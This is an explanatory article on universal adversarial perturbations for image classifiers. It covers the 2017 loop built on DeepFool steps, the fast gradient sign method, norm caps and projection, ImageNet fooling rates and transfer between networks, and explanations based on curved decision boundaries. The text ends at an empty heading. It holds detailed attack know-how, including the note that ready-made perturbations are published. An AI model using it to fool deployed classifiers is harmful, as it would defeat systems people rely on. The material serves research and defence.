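# Universal adversarial perturbations: the 2017 algorithm and its targeted versions

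## Classifiers, small perturbations and how their size is measured

A universal adversarial perturbation is a small, fixed pattern of changes to pixel values that makes an image classifier change its label for most images the pattern is added to. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that such patterns exist for the leading image networks of the time and gave an algorithm for finding them. The algorithm is usually dated 2017, when the paper appeared at a conference. One set of their patterns changed no pixel value by more than 10 on the standard scale of 0 to 255. Adding these patterns still changed the labels of 78% to 94% of images not used to compute them, depending on the network.

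### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x, with one number per pixel for a greyscale image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour one. It computes a score for each class it knows, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and outputs the class with the highest score, written C(x). Most networks also turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, but this preserves their order, so the label stays the same.

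Suppose a classifier gives a photograph scores of 5.0 for "cat", 4.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "truck", and so labels it "cat". If a slight change to the pixels lowers the "cat" score to 4.8 and raises the "dog" score to 4.8, the altered photograph lies on a decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible images where the two top scores are equal. Any further change in the same direction makes the label "dog". A tie between lower scores, such as "dog" and "truck" while "cat" still leads, does not affect the label.

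The distance from an image to the boundary depends on both the gap between the two scores and how steeply that gap changes as the pixels change. If the scores are weighted sums of the pixel values, the distance is exactly the gap divided by that steepness, so a gap of 0.4 can mean a very short distance when the gap changes steeply. DeepFool uses this fact to approximate the shortest way across the nearest boundary.

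### Changes made for one image and for all images

An adversarial perturbation for a single image x is a small change r that gives x + r a different label from x, although a person still sees the same thing in the picture. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces attacks of this kind on the simple classifiers in spam filters back to 2004. In 2013, two groups independently extended them to neural networks. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), from one of these groups, was a 2013 conference paper posted online four years later. Its attack followed the gradient of a malware detector's score, altering a malicious PDF file until the detector classified it as harmless.

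The other paper, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues' *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), started the work on images. They chose a label in advance and searched for the smallest r that would make the network assign it. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried. In their best-known figure, AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, labels a whole column of altered pictures "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or less than 2 steps out of 255. Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, fitted to a network, made it mislabel every digit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read but still left about half of them correctly labelled.

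Each image misclassified as an ostrich needed its own perturbation r, and a new image would have required a new search through the network. An attacker computes a universal perturbation v only once and then adds it unchanged to every image, including images that were not used to compute it.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the label at all, whether or not the original label was right. Its success is measured by the fooling rate, the share of images for which C(x + v) differs from C(x). Definitions vary, however, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) defines the fooling rate as the share of altered images that the model labels incorrectly. The choice matters for older networks. CaffeNet, a copy of AlexNet used in many of the early experiments, mislabels 42.6% of clean ImageNet validation images, so under the second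 definition a perturbation of zero would already have that fooling rate.

In the targeted case, also called all-to-one, the attacker picks a class t beforehand, and the targeted success rate is the share of images with C(x + v) = t. Even without a perturbation, an accurate classifier gives t to about a tenth of the images if there are ten equally common classes, and to about one in a thousand if there are a thousand. Any image that v moves into t from another class has changed its label, so the fooling rate of v is at least its targeted success rate minus this starting share. A high fooling rate does not guarantee a high targeted success rate, since a perturbation can change nearly every label and send hardly any images to t.

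Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that an untargeted attack on a single image amounts to trying every target and keeping the result closest to the original. The smallest untargeted change can therefore never be larger than the smallest targeted one. With only two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong label to reach, as Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) note in *Adversarial Examples*.

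### Two norms, and the scale of an ImageNet picture

A perturbation is a list of changes to the input values, and a norm measures its size. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value.

Take a greyscale image with four pixels of values 120, 200, 30 and 90, and three changes that someone might make to it:

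| Change to the four pixels | l2 norm | l∞ norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5, −5, 5, −5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10, −10, 10, −10 | 20 | 10 |

The first two changes have the same l2 norm, although one alters a single pixel and the other alters several. The first and third have the same l∞ norm, although the third alters four times as many pixels. The image has an l2 norm of about 252, so a change with an l2 norm of 10 is about 4% of that.

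The attacker sets a cap, ξ, on the norm of the universal perturbation v. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used ξ = 2,000 for the l2 norm and ξ = 10 for the l∞ norm. Images in the ImageNet validation set have an average l2 norm of about 50,000 and an average l∞ norm of about 250, so both caps are about 4% of the average image's norm. Akhtar and colleagues remark that a change of this size is often slightly visible, which is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their perturbations "quasi-imperceptible".

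The two caps allow different perturbations. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, a colour image consists of 150,528 numbers. An l2 norm of 2,000 spread evenly changes each number by about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. A perturbation that changes every number by 10, as the l∞ cap permits, has an l2 norm of about 3,900, nearly twice the l2 cap.

Image size also affects the l2 norm. A 32 × 32 image has 1/49 as many pixel values as a 224 × 224 image, so the same change to each value gives an l2 norm one-seventh as large. This makes l2 norms for small and large images hard to compare unless each is divided by the norm of a typical image of that size. Some papers also scale pixel values from 0 to 1, which divides every norm by 255, so the caps of 10 and 2,000 become about 0.04 and 7.8.

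*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that the average change needed to move an ImageNet picture across its nearest boundary was 0.27% of the picture's l2 norm for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet, another network of the period. The 4% l2 cap for a universal perturbation is about 15 to 20 times larger. The comparison is rough, since the two papers may have prepared their images differently, but it gives an idea of how much larger a perturbation an attacker needs when using one pattern for every image.

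Neither norm accurately measures how noticeable a change is to people. If a detailed photograph is shifted one pixel to the left, the change has a large l2 norm, but the picture looks the same. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and they use the common ones because earlier work did. Nearly all work on universal perturbations follows the same convention.

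### The fast gradient sign method

A year after the first results on deep networks, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a one-step method for computing a perturbation for a single image. It uses the loss J(x, y), which training reduces and which is large when the network gives label y a low probability. The gradient of the loss, ∇ₓJ, gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each pixel value increases slightly. The untargeted method uses only the sign of the gradient and changes every pixel value by the full cap ξ: x′ = x + ξ · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), where y is the image's present label. For four pixels with gradient 0.2, −0.01, 0.5 and −0.3, and a cap of 5, the change is 5, −5, 5, −5, the second row of the table above. The targeted version replaces y with the chosen class t and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for t and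 raises its probability: x′ = x − ξ · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)).

Such small changes can be enough because their effects add up across pixels. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m, then moving every pixel by ξ in the direction that raises the score raises it by ξ · m · n. The l∞ norm of the change is ξ however many pixels there are, but the effect on the score grows with n. Random noise of the same strength raises some terms and lowers others, so on average its effects cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same thing to happen to them.

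The method is fast but crude. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for caps between 2 and 32, so a cap 16 times larger changed the error rate by at most six percentage points. This is probably because the gradient describes the loss only close to the original image, and a long step in a fixed direction soon leaves that neighbourhood. When they took many small steps towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, computing a new gradient at each step and clipping the total change to the cap, the network misclassified more than 99% of the images.

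Those figures are for 2016 networks with ordinary training. Classifiers trained on perturbed images resist attacks better, though far from fully. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that one such ImageNet network labelled 75.0% of clean images correctly, and 53.6% after an attack fitted to each image with an l∞ cap of 4. Another network's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 38.8%. Models that process both images and text are also vulnerable. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack on them that needs gradients only from the part that processes the image.

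### The datasets and the attacker's access

Research in this field often uses two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. "ImageNet" usually means the 2012 competition version, which has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes and a validation set of 50,000 images.

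The attacker in the 2017 setting has access to the model, or at least to its gradients with respect to the input. Security researchers call this white-box access. It is a strong assumption, which NIST justifies as a way to test a system against the worst case. An attacker without the model can often train a substitute and compute the perturbation on that, hoping that it also works on the original. Biggio and colleagues had already tried this with a detector that they trained on separately collected files. The attacker needs access only to compute the perturbation v, because adding v to an image takes no knowledge of the network. The attacker also does not interfere with the model's training, unlike in a backdoor attack, where someone plants the response to a trigger pattern during training.

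The algorithm also needs a sample, X, of images like those the perturbation will later be applied to. For their main experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took 10,000 images from the ImageNet training set, ten per class on average, and tested the result on the 50,000 validation images. Keeping the two sets apart is essential because a pattern that fooled the network only on the images used to compute it would not be universal. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) also lists methods that work without any images, but the 2017 algorithm goes through X one image at a time and adjusts the perturbation v whenever adding it leaves the network's label for an image unchanged.

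## The 2017 algorithm, step by step

The algorithm searches for a vector v that satisfies two constraints. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (the 2017 paper, not the 2020 survey with the same title) they are:

- ‖v‖ ≤ ξ. The norm of v, either l2 or l∞, is at most the cap.
- P(C(x + v) ≠ C(x)) ≥ 1 − δ. For a natural image x picked at random, adding v changes the label with probability at least 1 − δ.

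The number δ is the largest share of failures the attacker will accept. With δ = 0.2, for example, v may leave the classifier's label unchanged for one image in five. The paper does not fix a value for δ. Neither constraint uses an image's correct label, so the attacker can work with unlabelled photographs.

Nobody can check the second constraint directly, because it concerns every natural image. The algorithm instead compares the fooling rate on the sample X with 1 − δ, and the attacker tests v on other images afterwards.

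### The loop

1. Set v to zero.
2. Take the next image x in X and compute the label of x + v.
3. If this label differs from C(x), then v already fools the network on x. Leave v as it is and go on to the next image.
4. If the label is still C(x), find the smallest extra change Δv that carries x + v across a decision boundary.
5. Add Δv to v. If the result exceeds the cap, project it back, and keep this as the new v.
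6. After the last image, measure the fooling rate of v on the whole of X. Stop if it has reached 1 − δ, and otherwise go through X again.

Step 4 starts from x + v, not x, so it finds only the change this image still needs after v is added. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* compares this method on CaffeNet with finding the smallest perturbation for each image separately and adding them all up. At a comparable l2 norm, the summed perturbation fooled the network on far fewer images.

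An image misclassified under v early in a pass may go back to its old label later, because each update for another image also changes v. The algorithm therefore measures the fooling rate again at the end of each pass and makes several passes. The loop stops only when this rate reaches the threshold. As published, it runs forever if no perturbation within the cap reaches the threshold on X, or if the updates never find one.

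In step 4, "smallest" always means smallest in the l2 norm, even when the cap is on the l∞ norm. There is no formula for this smallest change in a deep network, so the 2017 algorithm approximates it. Several methods for doing this were available by 2016, and the algorithm uses DeepFool because it is fast.

### The DeepFool step

DeepFool is easiest to derive for a classifier whose scores are weighted sums of the pixel values. The score of class k is then f_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k, where w_k is a list of weights, one per pixel value, and b_k is a constant. Let c be the present label. For any other class k, define

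- the score gap, g_k = f_c(x) − f_k(x), which is positive because c has the highest score;
- the weight difference, d_k = w_k − w_c.

Adding a change r to the image turns the gap into g_k − d_k · r. Class k therefore draws level with c when d_k · r = g_k. The product d_k · r is never larger than ‖d_k‖ times ‖r‖ (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and it is that large only if r points in the same direction as d_k. So r needs a length of at least g_k / ‖d_k‖, and the change that achieves this length is

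r = (g_k / ‖d_k‖²) · d_k.

DeepFool computes g_k / ‖d_k‖ for every class k except c, picks the class with the smallest value, and moves the image by the corresponding r. No other class j can overtake c before the image reaches the boundary with the chosen class, because the boundary with j would then have been closer and DeepFool would have picked j.

The nearest class is not always the one with the second-highest score. Suppose again that a photograph scores 5.0 for "cat", 4.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "truck", and that the weight differences have lengths of 0.1 for "dog" and 2 for "truck". The distance to "dog" is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, and the distance to "truck" is 4.7 / 2 = 2.35. "Truck" is therefore the nearest class, even though it has the lowest score.

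Close to any given image, the scores of a deep network behave almost like weighted sums, with the gradient of each score in place of its weights. Because this is only an approximation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the gradients at the image, take the step that would reach the nearest boundary if the scores were linear, and repeat from the new point until the label changes. The perturbation is the sum of the steps. On the networks they tested, this took fewer than three rounds.

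An example with a single pixel value x illustrates the repetition. Suppose x starts at 0 and the gap between the current label and its only rival is (3 − x)² − 1, which reaches zero at x = 2.

| Position | Gap | Rate at which the gap falls | Step = gap / rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 1.33 |
| 1.33 | 1.78 | 3.33 | 0.53 |
| 1.87 | 0.28 | 2.27 | 0.13 |
| 1.99 | | | |

With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding the zero of a function. The position approaches 2 but never passes it. With real networks too, DeepFool often ends up on the boundary instead of beyond it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore overshoot slightly by multiplying the total change by 1.02, which here gives 2.03, just past the boundary.

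DeepFool does not always find the shortest change. If the gap is 4 − x² and the image starts at x = 1, the boundary is 1 unit away, but the first linear step has a length of 1.5 because the gap falls faster as x increases. The DeepFool paper describes the method as greedy and does not guarantee the minimum, but it supports the method by comparing it with others. The fast gradient sign method, with its step set just large enough to make the network misclassify 90% of images, needed changes of 3.5% of the image's l2 norm on CaffeNet and 4.7% on GoogLeNet, more than ten times DeepFool's averages. The slower search that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 gave changes about the same size as DeepFool's, or slightly larger. On one CIFAR-10 network it took more than 50 seconds per image, against 1.1 seconds for DeepFool.

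DeepFool's small steps and its speed both matter inside the loop, because unnecessarily long steps would reach the cap on v's size sooner and the loop may need a DeepFool perturbation for every image in every pass. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured about 0.5 seconds per image for CaffeNet and 0.8 for GoogLeNet, on a modest graphics card of the time. A pass over 10,000 images would therefore take at most about 85 minutes for CaffeNet and 135 for GoogLeNet. It takes less time once v fools the network on most of the images, because the loop skips those.

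### Projection

Projection replaces a perturbation that exceeds the cap with the nearest one within the cap, measured by l2 distance. The operation is different for each of the two norms.

For the l2 norm, the permitted perturbations form a ball of radius ξ around zero. If v lies outside the ball, the nearest point in the ball is on the straight line from v to the centre, so projection rescales v to v · ξ / ‖v‖₂. A perturbation already inside the ball stays as it is. *L2-ball*, a reference page on projections, gives the same formula and Python code.

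For the l∞ norm, the cap applies to each pixel value separately, and the distance is a sum with one term per pixel value. Clipping therefore gives the nearest permitted perturbation. It sets any change above ξ to ξ and any change below −ξ to −ξ, and leaves the rest the same.

With a cap of 10 and a perturbation of 16, −4, 8 and 2 on four pixels, the results are:

| | Perturbation | l2 norm | l∞ norm |
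|---|---|---|---|
| Before projection | 16, −4, 8, 2 | 18.4 | 16 |
| Rescaled to an l2 cap of 10 | 8.7, −2.2, 4.3, 1.1 | 10 | 8.7 |
| Clipped to an l∞ cap of 10 | 10, −4, 8, 2 | 13.6 | 10 |

Rescaling shrinks every change in v by the same factor, so the direction of v stays the same, while clipping cuts only the largest changes and so alters the direction. After either operation, v may no longer move the current image across the boundary, even though it did before projection.

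The published projection limits only the size of v, so x + v can fall outside the valid pixel range. For example, a pixel value of 250 plus a change of 10 gives 260, which an ordinary image file cannot store. Many implementations therefore also clip v so that x + v stays within the valid range for the current image. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability*, prove that if an algorithm clips v this way for one image after another and v converges, it converges to a perturbation that is valid for every image in X at once. A black pixel in one image rules out darkening that pixel, and a white pixel in the same place in another image rules out brightening it, so with enough images this can prevent v from changing many pixels at all. They instead clip v to a fixed range based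 on the average of the ranges that the individual images allow.

Jin and colleagues say the 2017 method also has this problem. But the published update only projects onto the norm ball, so the objection applies only to implementations that also clip to the pixel range.

### A run on three images

A classifier with two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and three classes is enough to follow the whole loop by hand. Let the scores be

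A = 0, B = x₁ − 1, C = x₂ − 3,

and let X contain the images (0, 0), (0.2, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1). In all three, B and C have negative scores, so the classifier labels every image A. The weight difference between B and A is (1, 0), and between C and A it is (0, 1). Both have length 1, so the distance to each boundary is simply the score gap. Leave the cap aside for the moment and let the threshold be 100%.

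The loop starts with v = (0, 0).

The image (0, 0) still has label A. Its gap to B is 1 and its gap to C is 3, so B is nearer. DeepFool moves the image by 1 along x₁, and v becomes (1, 0).

Adding v to the image (0.2, 0.5) gives (1.2, 0.5), where B has a score of 0.2 and beats A. Since v already changes this image's label, the loop skips it.

**Image (−0.5, 1).** Adding v gives (0.5, 1), where B has a score of −0.5 and C has −2. The label is still A, and B's boundary is again the nearer one, at a distance of 0.5. DeepFool adds (0.5, 0), so v becomes (1.5, 0).

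After the pass, the loop tests v = (1.5, 0) on all of X. The images move to (1.5, 0), (1.7, 0.5) and (1, 1), where the scores of B are 0.5, 0.7 and 0. The third image is tied between A and B because the last step ended exactly on the boundary. The overshoot prevents this tie. If each step is 2% longer than the distance to the boundary, v is (1.02, 0) after the image (0, 0) and about (1.51, 0) at the end of the pass, and the classifier labels all three images B. The fooling rate is then 100%, and the loop stops after a single pass.

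All three images ended up in B because B was nearest each time, not because the attacker chose it. The dominant labels that appear on real networks show the same effect at a larger scale.

With a cap of ξ = 1.2, the update for (−0.5, 1) still gives (1.5, 0), but projection shortens it to (1.2, 0). At the end of the pass, (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.5) have the label B, but (−0.5, 1) moves only to (0.7, 1) and keeps the label A, so the fooling rate is two thirds. In the next pass, the loop skips the two images that v already fools, lengthens v to 1.5 for the remaining one, and projects it back to 1.2. Every later pass does the same. If the attacker set 1 − δ to 0.6, the loop would stop after the first pass. At 0.8 it would never stop, because no perturbation within the cap fools all three images, and the attacker would have to raise the cap or lower the threshold.

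### Results on ImageNet

For the main experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the loop on six networks from 2012 to 2015, with the sample of 10,000 images and the two caps from the previous section. The table below gives the fooling rates on the validation images. The right column shows how often the perturbation computed for VGG-19 under the l∞ cap fooled the other networks.

| Network | Fooling rate, l2 cap of 2,000 | Fooling rate, l∞ cap of 10 | Fooling rate of the VGG-19 perturbation, l∞ cap of 10 |
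|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% (its own) |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 58.0% |

Fooling rates on the validation images vary less between networks under the l2 cap (82.0% to 90.3%) than under the l∞ cap. The rates on X were almost the same. The largest drop from X to the validation images was 2.4 percentage points, for VGG-19 under the l2 cap, and the rates for CaffeNet and VGG-F under that cap were slightly higher on the validation images. The algorithm uses no validation images, so this is good evidence that it finds a property of the network rather than of the 10,000 images in X. Smaller samples give lower rates, though 500 images were enough to fool GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set.

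The l∞ cap gives higher fooling rates than the l2 cap on CaffeNet and VGG-F, the two shallowest networks, and lower rates on the other four. An l∞ cap of 10 allows almost twice the l2 norm that the l2 cap does, but the l2 cap lets the attacker change some pixels by much more than 10. Evidently, which of these matters more depends on the network, and the paper doesn't explain why.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* shows twelve altered images for GoogLeNet, four of which are mobile phone snapshots rather than ImageNet pictures. The network labelled two of the twelve as Indian elephants, two as African greys and two as macaws.

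The VGG-19 perturbation, computed without access to the other five networks, fools them on 53.6% to 73.5% of images. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* calls such perturbations "doubly universal" because they work across both images and networks. The VGG-16 perturbation fools the other networks on 55.8% to 73.1% of images, but the GoogLeNet perturbation does so on only 39.2% to 46.2%. Transfer works best between networks with similar designs. The perturbations for VGG-F and CaffeNet fool each other's networks on 72% to 74% of images, and the figure for VGG-16 and VGG-19 is 73%, but the CaffeNet perturbation fools VGG-16 and VGG-19 on only 39.9%.

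This is the paper's most practical result for an attacker who cannot see inside the target network. The official code repository for *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* makes an attack even easier because it contains ready-made perturbations for several ImageNet networks, along with the MATLAB and Python programs that compute them. Someone with no access to any model could add one of these perturbations to pictures.

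Later work has not always reproduced the original numbers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, ran the 2017 method as a baseline for a newer one, again with 10,000 training images and an l∞ cap of 10. Their fooling rates on the attacked network were:

- 84.3% for AlexNet (the original paper has 93.3% for its near-copy CaffeNet),
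- 75.4% for VGG-16 and 74.8% for VGG-19, about three points below the original figures,
- 55.0% for GoogLeNet, against 78.9%,
- 57.4% for ResNet-152, against 84.0%.

Transfer was weaker as well. Zhang and colleagues' VGG-19 perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 64.6% of images, but GoogLeNet on only 36.6%, AlexNet on 34.0% and ResNet-152 on 30.5%. They do not discuss the gap between their results and the original ones, though another table in their paper quotes the original rates for the 2017 method. The two teams probably used different trained copies of the networks, and they may have stopped the loop at different points. Since the user chooses both the threshold and the number of passes, two correct runs of the algorithm can give very different results. It seems safest to treat the 2017 figures as rates the method can reach with suitable settings.

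The method also works on newer networks. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested it on eight versions of ResNet-50, seven of which had learned their features from unlabelled images, and on several vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. They report accuracy on ImageNet instead of fooling rates:

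| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 76.1% | 13.7% |
| ResNet-50, MoCoV3 (no labels) | 74.6% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV (no labels) | 75.3% | 8.6% |
| Vision transformer, DINO ViT-B (no labels) | 78.0% | 8.5% |
| Vision transformer, MoCoV3 ViT-B (no labels) | 76.7% | 2.2% |

If the network classifies an image correctly without v and incorrectly with it, v has changed the predicted label. The fooling rate is therefore at least as large as the fall in accuracy, so it is at least 62% for the ResNet-50 trained with labels and at least 74% for the MoCoV3 transformer. These figures can't be used to rank the newer networks against the six from 2017, because the fall in accuracy also depends on the cap on the size of v. They are strong evidence, though, that universal perturbations are not peculiar to early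 network designs.

Çağatan and colleagues compared sixteen universal attacks. On the ResNet-50 trained with labels, only two lowered accuracy more than the 2017 method did, though the comparison is uneven because several of the others work without any images. One competitor keeps the image-by-image loop but replaces DeepFool with projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps within a cap. It barely lowered the same network's accuracy, leaving it at 71.3%. Different settings might have helped, but the result suggests that much of the loop's success comes from the DeepFool step.

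### Small enough, but not the smallest

Each DeepFool step is close to the smallest change that fools the network on one image, but the sum of these steps is not the smallest universal perturbation. The algorithm keeps v within the cap but does not minimize its length, and it stops as soon as v fools the network on enough of the sample. The order of the images also affects the result.

We can illustrate this with the three-class classifier from above and a new sample of two images, (0, 1.5) and (−1.2, 2), both of which the classifier labels A. We ignore the overshoot here.

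If (0, 1.5) comes first, B is nearest, at a distance of 1, and v becomes (1, 0). Adding v moves the other image to (−0.2, 2), which is 1.2 from B and 1 from C. DeepFool therefore moves it toward C, and the final v is (1, 1), with an l2 norm of 1.41.

If the algorithm processes (−1.2, 2) first, C is nearest, at a distance of 1, and v becomes (0, 1). The other image then sits at (0, 2.5), where C is 0.5 away and B is still 1 away. DeepFool moves it toward C again, so v ends as (0, 1.5), with an l2 norm of 1.5.

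Both perturbations change the labels of both images, but they differ in direction, length, and the wrong labels they produce. The loop would accept either one under a cap of 1.5, and it does not check whether a shorter one exists.

The same happens on ImageNet. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled X five times and obtained five different perturbations, which look alike in style but not in detail. They compared pairs using the normalised inner product, which is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products divided by the product of the two l2 norms. It is 1 for two perturbations with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. No pair exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of at least 84 degrees. Two random patterns of this size would typically have an inner product of about 0.003, positive or negative, so a value near 0.1 could still reflect some common structure.

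An attacker can produce a new perturbation by reshuffling the sample, so a filter that recognises one known pattern offers little protection. A defender can also generate several perturbations and train a network against them. The 2017 paper did this with ten, with only modest success.

The loop succeeded with caps of 2,000 on the l2 norm and 10 on the l∞ norm, but these may not be the smallest caps that would work. An attacker who wants a smaller perturbation has to lower the cap ξ and rerun the loop until it no longer reaches the fooling-rate threshold. Even then, a perturbation within the lower cap might exist that the loop missed because of an unlucky order of images or its greedy updates.

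## Why one perturbation changes most labels and sends them to a few classes

Each step of the 2017 loop finds a change for a single image, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that these changes will work together. If the nearest boundary lay in a different direction for every image, the steps would mostly interfere with one another. But the resulting perturbation fools networks on thousands of images the loop never processed, so the boundaries around different images must have something in common. One explanation is based on the position and shape of the decision boundaries, and another on the patterns a network has learned to recognise.

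### Shared directions

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, the universal perturbation with an l2 norm of 2,000 fools CaffeNet on about 85% of images, while a random vector of the same norm fools it on only 10%.

Random vectors are poor at changing labels because image space has so many dimensions. A random vector of length L has a component of only about L/√d along any given direction, where d is the number of pixel values. For an image with 150,528 values, √d is 388, so a random vector of length 2,000 typically moves the image only about 5 units towards or away from a given boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random vector needs a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical ImageNet picture. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, even the best universal perturbation would have to be about that long, but the one they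 found is a tenth of that length.

To see how the decision boundaries near different images line up, "Universal adversarial perturbations" computes r(x), the smallest change that fools the classifier, for many validation images x. The shortest path from a point to a surface meets the surface at a right angle, so the direction of r(x) shows which way the nearest boundary faces. The paper divides each r(x) by its length, so that every image counts equally, and uses the results as the columns of a matrix.

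The singular values of this matrix measure how much its columns share directions. The first singular vector is the direction along which the columns have the largest total squared component, and the square of the first singular value is that total. The second singular vector is the direction with the largest such total among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. In the hand-worked run on three images, every image had its nearest boundary in the direction (1, 0), so the singular values are √3 and 0. In the later example with two images, the nearest boundaries lay in the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both singular values are 1.

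The singular values fall quickly for CaffeNet but slowly for a matrix of random unit vectors, so most of the directions lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than image space.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images they had not used to build the matrix. The vector changed the labels of nearly 38% of these images. This fits the calculation above, since a random vector of norm L drawn from a 100-dimensional subspace has a component of about L/10 along a given direction in it, 39 times as large as if it were drawn from the full image space.

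The rise from 10% to 38% is good evidence that shared directions matter, but it leaves 47 percentage points unexplained. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of direction, since their algorithm builds a vector that works for as many images as possible instead of picking one at random. The sign of the vector probably matters too. A random vector is as likely to point away from an image's nearest boundary as towards it, so it can push at most about half the images across their nearest boundary, though it may push images across other boundaries. Their later work suggests another reason, that the subspace of shortest changes is not the best place to look for such a vector.

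### Curved boundaries

The later paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), proves one theorem for flat boundaries and one for curved ones. Both theorems express lengths as multiples of the distance from an image to its nearest boundary, and both assume this distance is the same for all images.

The flat theorem shows that if the directions of the shortest changes lie entirely in a subspace of m dimensions, there is a vector v with a norm of at most √(e·m)/δ such that either v or −v changes the label of all but a share δ of images. The proof averages over random vectors in the subspace. If they succeed on an average share 1 − δ of images, at least one must do that well.

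With m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the limit is about 82 times the distance to the boundary. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, m is 999 and the limit is about 260. Deep networks usually need a subspace with more dimensions than they have classes, so their limit is higher. Real universal perturbations are only about 15 to 20 times as long as the average DeepFool change. The theorem allows such short perturbations but does not explain them.

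The curvature of decision boundaries can explain why one perturbation changes most labels. Suppose an image is 1 unit from a boundary and moves parallel to it. If the boundary is flat, the image never reaches it. If the boundary curves around the image in an arc of radius 5, the image is 4 units from the centre, and a sideways move of 3 units reaches the boundary because 3² + 4² = 5². A move of 3 units in the opposite direction also reaches it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a boundary that bends towards the image positively curved.

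Their second theorem assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary near almost every image is positively curved along most directions. The number κ measures the curvature and is larger for a tighter bend. There is then a universal perturbation with a norm of at most

√(2 ln(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

that fools the classifier on all but a share δ + β of images, where β is the chance that a random direction in the subspace is not curved enough. With m = 100, δ = 0.2 and κ = 0.1, the limit is about 5.3 times the distance to the boundary, compared with 82 under the flat theorem. The curved theorem makes no assumption about which way the boundaries face.

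Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on the small network LeNet, trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 training images, they measured how the boundary bends in every direction at the point nearest the image. They averaged these measurements and kept the subspace spanned by the few directions with the largest average curvature. The boundary near 1,000 validation images was also positively curved along most directions in this subspace. They then drew random vectors from the subspace and scaled them to a fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool the network on most images. These vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of validation images, about as many as the 2017 algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 training images to do so. Random vectors from the subspace built from the shortest label-changing perturbations changed clearly fewer labels.

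They also plotted slices through the decision boundaries of CaffeNet and LeNet along perturbations from the 2017 algorithm. The boundaries curve strongly in these directions but are nearly flat along random ones. The algorithm does not explicitly search for curvature. A subspace computed for CaffeNet also gave mostly positive curvature on VGG-16, which would help explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks.

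The evidence is strongest for LeNet, a much smaller network than the ImageNet classifiers, because the fooling rate was measured on it. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review, also cautions that a curved boundary is not generally easier to cross than a flat one, because the difficulty depends on how far away the boundary is. In neural networks, however, attacks tend to succeed in the curved directions.

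### Where the changed labels go

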